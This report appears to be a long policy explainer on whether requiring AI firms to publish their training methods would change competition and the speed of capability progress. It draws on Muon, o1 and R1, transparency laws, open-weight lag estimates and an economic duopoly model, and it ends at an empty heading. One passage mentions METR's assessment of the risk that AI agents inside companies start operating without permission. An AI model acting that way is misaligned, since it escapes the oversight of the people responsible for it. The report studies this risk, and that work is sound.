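# Does disclosing AI methods change what firms compete on and how fast capabilities advance?

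## What does it mean to disclose AI methods, and why might it matter?

An AI method is knowledge about how to build or train an AI system, such as a network design, a training recipe or a way of making training data. People in the field also call methods algorithms or techniques. Some developers publish their methods and others keep them secret, and researchers disagree about whether governments should require publication. Such a rule might change how fast AI advances and what companies spend their research money on, including how much goes to making AI systems safe and reliable.

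In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. One part of the plan, total research transparency, would let the public see nearly all research at the leading AI companies as it happens, but not the weights (the numbers a trained model consists of).

Suppose a company discovers a trick that halves the computing power needed to train a model. If the law makes it publish immediately, every rival can use the trick in its next model. If the law allows a year's delay, the company can first train one or two models at a lower cost than its rivals. If it never has to publish, it keeps that advantage until someone leaks the trick, rediscovers it or finds a better one.

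The value of a year's secrecy depends on how fast rivals improve their own methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting methods from theft (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, rivals would match the company's saving by other routes in about eight months, so a rule requiring disclosure after a year might do the company little harm. The trick could still be useful to rivals at that point, since it might add to the savings they had already found.

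Something close to this has happened. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, released free code for a new optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors during training into changes to its weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adapts the change to each weight separately. Muon takes a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the change, so that learning does not run along a few dominant directions. It did well on small models. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI then tried it on larger ones: Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, saw the gains shrink and worked out two repairs. Their corrected rule fits on one line:

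new W = W − η (0.2 · √max(A, B) · O + λW)

Here W is a matrix of weights with A rows and B columns, O is the evened-out change and η sets the size of the step. One repair, the factor 0.2 · √max(A, B), keeps changes to matrices of different shapes at a similar size. The other, λW, shrinks the weights a little at every step so that they do not grow too large. With both repairs, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the computation. Moonshot published the rule, the code and a trained model. In April 2026 its competitor DeepSeek (2026) listed Muon among the methods behind its V4 models. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI software library, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI also used Muon for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights.

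Publication also let outsiders check the saving, and they found a smaller one. Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers and put the advantage of Muon's type over a well-tuned AdamW at 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. In the tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when measured by training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. The 52% figure is therefore specific to Moonshot's set-up and its way of counting.

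### What, to whom and when

Developers can reveal more than their methods. Publishing a model's weights lets other people run it but does not show them how to make it. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whether or not its methods are public. DeepSeek publishes V4's weights and code and names its main design choices, but it describes the data for the first and largest stage of training only as public material from the internet and licensed material from other providers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Bostrom (2017) adds safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals to the list of things a developer can reveal, and points out that openness about each of them comes in degrees.

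Method disclosure means revealing how a product is built. It differs from outcome disclosure, which means revealing how the product performs, including its test results, accidents and defects. When a carmaker publishes crash-test results, it helps buyers choose a car, but publishing its engine drawings would help rivals build one. A rule requiring outcome disclosure could therefore push companies to compete on safety without exposing their technical secrets. Evidence that such a rule worked would not show that forcing companies to publish their methods would work too.

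Information about methods can overlap with information about what a product does or how safe it is. Seeing what a product does is sometimes enough to start copying it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Some safety questions are also about methods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, recently questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a public report. A METR staff member writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR could ask whether a model's design let it think in a form other than English, and that all four companies answered that theirs did not. Those answers would hardly help a rival train a model. METR could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail". Each question needed an obvious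 link to risk, which left little room to discover a danger that nobody had thought of beforehand.

The companies could also redact their answers, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all of them. The effects of disclosure depend on its audience. A regulator or auditor bound by confidentiality can inspect a method without changing what competitors know. Companies could also share methods with each other but not the public. Publishing a method makes it available to academics, journalists, competitors and foreign governments at once. Competitors need the method if disclosure is meant to remove the reward for racing, but not necessarily if it is meant to let outsiders catch dangerous work.

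They also have to get it soon enough. A developer can disclose during the work (as under total research transparency), at release (as Moonshot and DeepSeek did), or after a fixed lag. Disclosure during the work can stop two companies from running the same experiment. A year later is too late to prevent that, but the delay gives the inventor some time to use the result before others learn of it.

### What the inventor keeps and what others gain

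Economists use the term "spillover" for the benefit that others get from a firm's research without paying for it. DeepSeek got one from Muon. Moonshot's two repairs are follow-on innovation, which means later invention that builds on an earlier one. Moonshot could make them because Jordan and colleagues had published first.

Duplication is research that rediscovers what another firm already knows. The Muon work came close to this even though everyone was working in the open. Liu and colleagues mention other researchers who were adding the same weight-shrinking step, or working on the same problem of step sizes, at about the same time. Secrecy can make the overlap larger and longer, and companies then repeat each other's failed experiments as well as their successful ones.

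An invention's appropriability is the share of its value that the inventing firm can keep. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that many methods are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". If a company published a method that halves the cost of training, it would still save that money on its own models, but it would lose its cost advantage over competitors. Competition might then force companies to pass most of the saving on to customers as lower prices, or they might all spend it on bigger models and end up roughly where they stood relative to one another.

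Lead time is how long an inventor stays ahead before rivals can match it. Publication shortens lead time but does not eliminate it. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort even when nobody hides anything. Lead times also vary widely without any disclosure rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years.

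A complement is something that becomes more valuable when a shared good is cheap or free. For AI methods, the obvious complement is computing power. A training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some of the most important gains from better methods grow with scale, so they have helped developers with large amounts of computing power more than smaller developers. A company with enough data centres could therefore benefit from a rule requiring firms to publish their methods, even if it had to publish its own inventions. Bostrom compares such a company to a mining firm that invents a way to reach ore in its own ground and profits even though other firms are free to copy the technique.

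### Why secrecy is the default

Firms in other industries have long used secrecy to protect their inventions. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories of American manufacturers in 1994 and asked how they protected the profits from their inventions. In most industries, firms relied most on secrecy and lead time and least on patents. Secrecy was commonly the main protection for new processes, as opposed to new products. An AI training method is also a process, and customers can use the finished model without seeing how it was trained.

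To get a patent, an inventor publishes the details of an invention, and in return the law bars others from using it without permission for a limited time. Patent law aims to make invention profitable and to give later inventors something to build on. This looks like a poor bargain for the inventor of a training method, who would give up the secret for a right that is hard to enforce. Some training tricks leave no visible sign in the finished model, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so a patent holder would struggle to discover that a rival was using the method.

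Secrecy has drawbacks too. A method that fits in a few lines can leak in one conversation. Talented researchers also like to publish because it builds their reputation with other employers, and Bostrom sees this as a self-interested reason for companies to allow it. He was writing in 2017, when the large AI laboratories routinely published much of their work.

### Faster, slower or somewhere else

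One prediction is that compulsory publication would speed up AI progress. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so the direct effect of publishing is that more developers work with the best known methods. They duplicate less work, and more of them could find the next improvement. Muon's history fits this account well. It was released for free, Moonshot repaired it, and two other companies then used it in their models.

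The opposite prediction is that companies would find fewer new methods if they had to disclose them. Finding a method costs money, mostly for experiments that fail. If every rival will have the result next week, each company does better to let the others pay. Bostrom traces to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow the argument that some monopoly profit, though unwelcome to current customers, funds later inventions. People who want AI to slow down would see this as a reason to support the rule.

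Another view is that companies would keep spending if methods were disclosed, but would shift the money to things that publication does not give away, such as chips, private data, customer support or a reputation for reliability. The survey by Cohen and colleagues gives this some support, since firms usually relied on several kinds of protection together and would have others left if one disappeared. In AI, much of the money might go to computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance of the most capable models to the amount of computing power used to train them. Amodei said at the same event that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year while companies' spending rose about tenfold, because cheaper intelligence made it worth buying more. He runs a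 company that raises money on this expectation, and spending could have risen for other reasons. But if he is right, sharing a method that halves the cost of training could lead companies to train larger models rather than spend less.

This argument does not guarantee that the money moves towards safety. Bostrom worries that, in the longer term, openness would bring competitors closer together, and that in a close race no developer could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down or reduced performance without falling behind. He reaches no firm conclusion about whether a compulsory rule would speed progress. He thinks it more plausible that a single developer's own decision to be more open would do so, because other developers' incentives would stay mostly the same.

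That difference limits what we can infer from Muon. Jordan and Moonshot chose to publish, presumably because it suited them, so their choice is weak evidence of what would happen if a company had to reveal a secret it would rather keep. A change in the law that forced some firms to disclose but not other, similar firms would provide better evidence. If disclosure speeds up progress, the affected firms and their rivals should produce more follow-on innovation and repeat less of each other's work. If it makes invention unprofitable, research spending should fall, most of all where firms had relied mainly on secrecy to protect their inventions.

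Work by Mertens and colleagues suggests what to measure in AI. Using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they separated the effect of computing power from improvements that all developers shared and from advantages particular to one company. The shared improvements cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Under all of the predictions, a publication rule should shrink the company advantages but not eliminate them, because they also reflect good data and good engineering. The predictions differ on whether the shared improvements would then come faster or slower.

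The number of published methods and total research spending would both be misleading measures of how a publication rule affects research. The number of published methods would rise even if companies were inventing less, because they would have to publish methods they had previously kept secret. Total spending can hide a change of direction, because it stays the same when a company moves $10 million from searching for new methods to buying chips or testing for dangerous failures.

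## What do AI firms disclose now, and how long do their secrets last?

A rule requiring AI companies to publish their methods would change little if they already published most of them, or if rivals learned the rest within weeks. The leading companies now publish much less about training than they did ten years ago, so a rule could make them disclose much more. But the available evidence suggests that their secrets last only between a few months and a little over a year.

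### From open papers to withheld recipes

In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. They described the layer sizes, optimizer settings, public translation data and hardware. Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. They also released code. Anyone with similar equipment could rebuild the system, and OpenAI based its first GPT model on the same design a year later.

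OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, included pages of exam results and safety tests but left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the make-up of the data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly earlier.

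In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had also tightened its internal review and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher doubted that the company would allow the transformer paper to be published today. Researchers dislike waiting to publish, so Google presumably chose six months because it expected much of the commercial advantage to be gone by then.

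A yearly academic index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall probably overstates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 edition added new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens to their models after release. Disclosure of outcomes has held up better than disclosure of methods, as companies usually published test results for capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

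Open-weight developers reveal more, but rarely everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for. Some other developers, such as the nonprofit institute Ai2, release their training data and code as well as their weights, and Lambert reserves the term "open source" for them in *Open Language Models* (2026).

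### What the law requires

Neither European nor American law requires an AI company to publish its training methods in enough detail for a rival to use them. The table lists the main rules, along with a bill introduced in Congress in March 2026.

| Rule | What developers must reveal | Who sees it | How much concerns methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: training-data summary | Types of data, main sources, whether the data includes protected works | The public | Little: mostly where the data came from |
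| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Design, training techniques, main design choices, computing power | The EU's AI Office, on request and in confidence | A lot, but rivals do not see it |
| California AB 2013 | Sources and size of datasets, copyright, licences, personal information, cleaning, synthetic data | The public | Some, in a high-level summary |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, serious incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | Almost none |
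| H.R. 8094 (a bill) | Some information on how developers train and test their models | The public | Depends on the regulator |

Only the EU's technical documentation rule requires firms to describe their methods in detail. Competitors never see the documents, so the rule doesn't reduce the reward for racing.

Even the EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data, which began in August 2025, had little effect on the largest companies at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found only five summaries to grade by March 2026. Four passed, including those from the open-source company Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. The European Commission could not enforce the requirement until later in 2026, and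 Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the delay. Small teams had managed to comply, so the work involved was probably not what stopped the larger companies.

AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to making developers publish their methods. They must describe how they cleaned and processed their data, and whether and how they used synthetic (computer-generated) data. This reveals only a little about their methods, and outsiders can hardly check what a company writes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may have learned from a document without ever reproducing it. Testing the finished model therefore cannot establish whether a developer's list of sources is complete.

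xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It argued that details of its datasets were trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation. A company in court has reason to exaggerate the value of its secrets. But it would not be surprising if data were the part xAI most wanted to protect, since better data seems to account for much of the recent progress in training.

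SB 53 is a safety law whose main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but may redact trade secrets. Anthropic, one of the regulated companies, had asked for something similar in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposed that large developers publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests for each model, with redactions allowed. It did not propose that they publish training methods.

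The federal bill would let the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, decide the details of what developers must disclose. The bill's lead sponsor, Representative Don Beyer, consulted the industry while drafting it and told Bloomberg Government that he does not want companies "giving away their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). Total research transparency would therefore break with both existing law and the aims of the sponsors of new transparency laws.

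### What outside evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators can see more than the public can, but companies have some control over what they share with them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used answers from four companies to assess the risk that AI agents inside those companies would start operating without permission. Cotra, who worked on the assessment, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

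METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. This offers some reassurance about the redactions, but not about questions METR was never able to ask. Confidentiality also kept METR's staff from discussing the material with a wider group for months. When they finally could, Cotra recalls, their peers raised many considerations that the small team had not thought of.

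A dispute over newer and closer forms of evaluator access became public in October 2026. The month before, Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published. The companies were particularly worried that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

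*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when those cuts are large. One of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, so the terms may have changed since.

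Confidential inspection should in principle let outsiders check for danger without helping competitors, but these negotiations suggest that companies do not fully believe it does, because evaluators can change jobs or work for several clients. Another person with knowledge of past reviews told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers its crucial intellectual property.

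### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

The best-known recent case of a secret method and its rediscovery began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first widely available reasoning model. OpenAI explained in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach the model to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering. The model improved with more of this training and when it spent longer on each question. On the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

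OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the data or the amount of computing power. It also showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Rivals might have trained their own models on the full text.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights and a paper about how it had trained the model. On the AIME, R1 solved 79.8% of problems and the newest version of o1 solved 79.2%. DeepSeek had started from its existing language model, V3. In the simplest version of the experiment, called R1-Zero, the model wrote several answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct and for keeping to the right format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

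advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage made the model more likely to write similar answers, and a negative one made it less likely. The model needed no human examples of good reasoning at this stage. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. R1 itself took more steps, including an initial round of training on several thousand worked examples to make its reasoning easier to read.

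DeepSeek also reported that rewarding individual reasoning steps had not worked well for it, and neither had searching through a tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 worked in one of these ways, so the failures were useful to report. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, and within days Hugging Face had started an open project to rebuild the missing parts.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. But press reports of a reasoning project at OpenAI go back to November 2023, and if they described the work that became o1, the company's lead was at least fourteen months. OpenAI's announcement may have shortened that lead, because it revealed that reinforcement learning worked and that more of it worked better, so other companies knew where to use their computing power. Moonshot AI described a similar approach for its model Kimi k1.5 within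 days of R1's release.

Observers disagree about how much DeepSeek worked out for itself. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. If so, R1 owed some of its quality to access to a competitor's product, which keeping methods secret does not prevent. Either way, a disclosure rule with a six-month delay would have made no difference to DeepSeek, because R1 came out before the six months were up.

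### The gap between closed and open-weight models

A broader measure of how long secrets last is how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Earlier releases were in the same range, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

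Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it counted back to the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, given the uncertainty in both scores. The average rose to six months when the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was about three months, so the gap may have widened slightly while the leading companies were publishing less. Greater secrecy could explain that, but so could the companies' faster growth in computing power.

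Specialised tests tend to show larger gaps. Epoch AI's newer measurements, collected in its *Open-weight models*, put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months behind on reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

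The general figures are probably too low. Open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests, so the models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also have stronger unreleased models, which none of the comparisons include.

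The gap is less clear evidence of how long secrets last, because it measures how long rivals take to match a model's ability rather than to learn its method. A rival can catch up without learning the method by training on the leader's outputs, finding a different method or buying more chips. A rival can also know the leader's exact method but lack the money to copy it.

The gap between closed and open-weight models also leaves out the rivals that matter most in a race, the other closed developers. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158 on the group's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156. The margins of error are wider than those differences. The average gap to open-weight models was 8 points, or four months, so a 2-point lead would amount to perhaps one month. Keeping many of their methods from each other did not give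 any of these three companies much of a lead in the models they sold.

### Leaks in other industries

Firms in other industries also lose their secrets quickly. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They typically learned the details of how it worked within about a year. Rivals got this information through suppliers, customers, employees who changed jobs, informal talk among engineers, patent applications and reverse engineering. Processes leaked more slowly than products, which fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that secrecy was commonly firms' main way of protecting new processes.

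The four-month figure is not directly comparable with Mansfield's longer ones. His respondents estimated when rivals had the information, while the AI figures measure when rivals released a product that did as well. The AI count also starts later, at a closed model's release, when the company has already had the secret for a while. Counting from the first reports of OpenAI's reasoning project gives at least fourteen months, which is well within the ordinary industrial range.

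Mansfield also found that knowing about an invention is only part of copying it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), he and two colleagues found that imitators spent about 65% as much as the original inventor and took about 70% as long. If AI were similar, rivals would still have a lot of work to do even if methods were published immediately. Many training methods probably take less work to copy, since a method that can be described in a few lines takes little time to try. Methods that need new data or new infrastructure may be closer to the products Mansfield studied.

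### How much of a model's performance comes from secrets?

The value of publication depends on how much better a company's methods are than the ones everybody has. Mertens and colleagues estimated this with a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on a result. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation to their 809 language models:

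log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(computing power) + period + company + model

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), which gives a more even scale near 0% and 100%. The period term stands for shared improvements, the company term for a developer's lasting advantage, and the model term for whatever remains. Company advantages explained 14–18% of the differences in scores.

They matter less at the frontier. The best model in the first part of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Computing power grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9. Shared improvements add 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds 0.3. The model term subtracts 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its computing power less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative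 to Meta's.

If OpenAI had published everything behind its lasting advantage of 0.3, and Meta had been able to use all of it, Meta would have gained as much, by these estimates, as from 2.2 times the computing power. That would have raised a model's score from 50% to about 57%. The computing budgets of notable models have been growing about fourfold a year, so Meta could have made the same gain with roughly seven months of ordinary growth. OpenAI would have gained nothing directly, since it already had the methods. Publishing a small private advantage can therefore bring rivals only slightly closer, and it can push the frontier forward only if they build on it.

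Secrets matter more for small models that need little computing power. Mertens and colleagues compared the smallest models from major developers that could pass a low threshold on the test. The computing power needed to pass fell 50-fold over the period, and company advantages contributed about as much to the fall as shared improvements. A publication rule might therefore do more to spread existing abilities to models that use less computing power than to change which companies lead.

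*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* studied where the gains from better methods came from by training small transformers, removing recent improvements one at a time, and measuring how much more computing power the model then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the actual total was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped.

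The largest gains came from two changes whose value grows with scale. One was the switch to transformers from the older LSTM design, which reads text one piece at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a gain from this switch of 7.9 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, and extrapolates to 352 times at the computing budgets of 2023. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind published in 2022 and which adds a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the explained gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Companies published both openly. This suggests that a rare idea from one laboratory can matter more than dozens of small tricks, so the most important effect of secrecy might be to keep the next such idea from spreading. However, the experiments could only cover methods that were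 already public, and the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from very small models.

Neither study covers data in much depth. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The models were small, and large ones may benefit less from careful filtering. But if the pattern holds, a rule that made companies publish their architectures and optimizers but not their data preparation would miss most of what makes training more efficient.

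### Why a small share may still matter

Secrets may matter more than the regression suggests, because its estimates for the most secretive companies are weak. It estimates that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no advantage. Outsiders had to guess how much data and computing power went into many of the closed models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates can shift them by nearly a factor of ten.

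The company term also misses short-lived secrets. If a company uses a new trick in one model, the regression attributes it mostly to that model. If the trick leaks and everyone adopts it, it becomes a shared improvement. The model term accounts for 47% of the differences across the full set of models. Some of this could be know-how that rivals lacked at the time, but some is specialisation and luck, and the data cannot separate them.

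Computing power and methods are hard to separate in any case. Patel and Han argue that research on model design mainly helped by making larger training runs possible, because it stopped them from breaking down or running out of memory. A company that solved such a problem in secret could train a much larger model than its rivals, and the result would appear in the regression as an effect of computing power.

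The most serious omission is reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues left out because they lacked data on how much computing power the models use while reasoning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. At fourfold growth a year, a company would need about twenty months to get that gain from larger budgets alone, but DeepSeek got it in about four months. So although a new discovery gives a company a large advantage for a short time, its lasting advantage may be small. If so, a publication rule's effect on competition will depend mostly on whether companies have to publish within those first few months.

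## In theory, does sharing methods speed research up or slow it down?

If a new method gives a company a lead of only a few months, a disclosure rule that removes that lead could discourage the company from looking for the next method. But the rule could also let every company build on the new method. Economists have studied this trade-off since the early 1960s and have reached different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how research works.

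Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that once someone finds a better way to make something, letting another producer use it costs almost nothing, so the most efficient price for the knowledge is zero. But at that price, nobody has a financial reason to look for it. Patents and secrecy create a reward by keeping others from using the discovery, but the better they work, the less the knowledge gets used. Arrow expected private firms to do too little research, partly for this reason and partly because research is risky. He thought governments or other bodies that do not depend on profit would have to pay for some of it.

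Arrow also pointed out that earlier knowledge is the main input to new inventions, apart from the inventor's talent. Inventors find it especially hard to charge others for using their knowledge this way. Someone who discovers that a metal resists heat might collect a fee from manufacturers who use the metal, but not from a chemist who reads the result and tests a related metal. Arrow argued that researchers would ideally choose each new project using all the available information, but competing firms do not share all of it with each other.

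Michael Spence considered both sides in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984). A firm does less research when its rivals can copy the results, but the industry also needs less research, because each result lowers everyone's costs. Spence suggested that subsidies could restore the incentive while still letting the knowledge spread. Under a publication rule without subsidies, either effect could be larger.

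### Two firms and a copied share

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out the answer for an industry with two identical firms that make the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do. Then both see what their costs are and decide how much to produce. Firm 1's cost of making one unit is

unit cost = A − x₁ − s · x₂

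Here A is the cost before any research, x₁ is the saving from firm 1's own research, x₂ is the saving from its rival's research and s is the share of the rival's saving that firm 1 can copy for free. The share s ranges from 0, when secrets never leak, to 1, when each firm gets everything the other discovers. Research that saves x costs g · x²/2, so saving twice as much costs four times as much. Customers pay a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output, a is the price at which sales would fall to zero and b is how fast the price drops as output grows.

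The way to solve the model is to start with production. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other firm produces. Firm 1 then makes

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − s)x₁ + (2s − 1)x₂] / 3b

Copying reduces the reward for research through the factor 2 − s. One unit of research lowers firm 1's own cost by 1, which raises its output by 2/3b. It also lowers the rival's cost by s, so the rival produces more and firm 1 loses s/3b of output. Even perfect copying (s = 1) therefore only halves the benefit to firm 1.

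Firm 1's profit from production is b · q₁². It keeps adding research until a little more would raise this profit by no more than it costs:

(2(2 − s) / 9b) · [(a − A) + (2 − s)x₁ + (2s − 1)x₂] = g · x₁

Because the firms are identical, they do the same amount of research, x. The two research terms in the square brackets then add up to (1 + s)x, and rearranging gives

x = (a − A)(2 − s) / (4.5bg − (2 − s)(1 + s))

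Each firm cuts its costs by a total of (1 + s)x, which is its own saving plus what it copies. The table shows what happens as the copied share, s, rises when a is 200, A is 100, b is 1 and g is 2.

| Copied share | Own research | Total cost reduction | Research spending per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.6 | 28.6 | 816 | 1,020 |
| 25% | 25.7 | 32.1 | 660 | 1,279 |
| 50% | 22.2 | 33.3 | 494 | 1,481 |
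| 75% | 18.3 | 32.1 | 337 | 1,603 |
| 100% | 14.3 | 28.6 | 204 | 1,633 |

Full sharing produces the same progress as perfect secrecy with a quarter of the spending, and a copied share of one half produces the most progress. The pattern does not depend on the numbers chosen here, because the copied share, s, affects total cost reduction only through (2 − s)(1 + s). This product equals 2 when s is 0 or 1 and peaks at 2.25 when s is one half.

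In this model, a publication rule would therefore speed up progress if it moved the copied share closer to one half, and slow it down if it moved the share further away. For example, progress would speed up if the share rose from 10% to 60%, but slow down if it rose from 50% to 90%. AI companies' secrets already leak within months, so the share is probably well above zero today, though how far above is unclear.

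d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), a correction published under the same title, listed several things that affect the share of research that leaks to rivals. For example, general research leaks more than work on a specific product, and firms copy more easily when their products are standardised. A law can change what firms publish, but it can't change all of these conditions.

The profit figures help explain why firms keep secrets even though both would earn more if they shared. With the same numbers, if one firm publishes everything and the other publishes nothing, the publisher's profit falls to 408, while the secretive firm earns 2,296. Each firm therefore does better by keeping its methods secret, whatever the other does, so each earns 1,020 instead of the 1,633 it would earn if both shared. A rule requiring both to publish everything would raise their profits. Customers would gain nothing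 from it, because the price is the same whether both firms publish everything or both publish nothing.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered firms that agree on their research budgets but still compete for customers. Each then takes into account that its research helps the other. With full sharing, the firms in the example would each do 40 units of research instead of 14.3, and their costs would fall by 80 instead of 28.6. Without any sharing, joint budgets would have the opposite effect and cut each firm's research from 28.6 to 12.5, because each firm would stop spending money to take customers from the other. So an agreement on budgets would slow research if methods stayed secret and speed it up if firms shared them. A publication rule alone leaves each company to set its own budget.

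### What the result depends on

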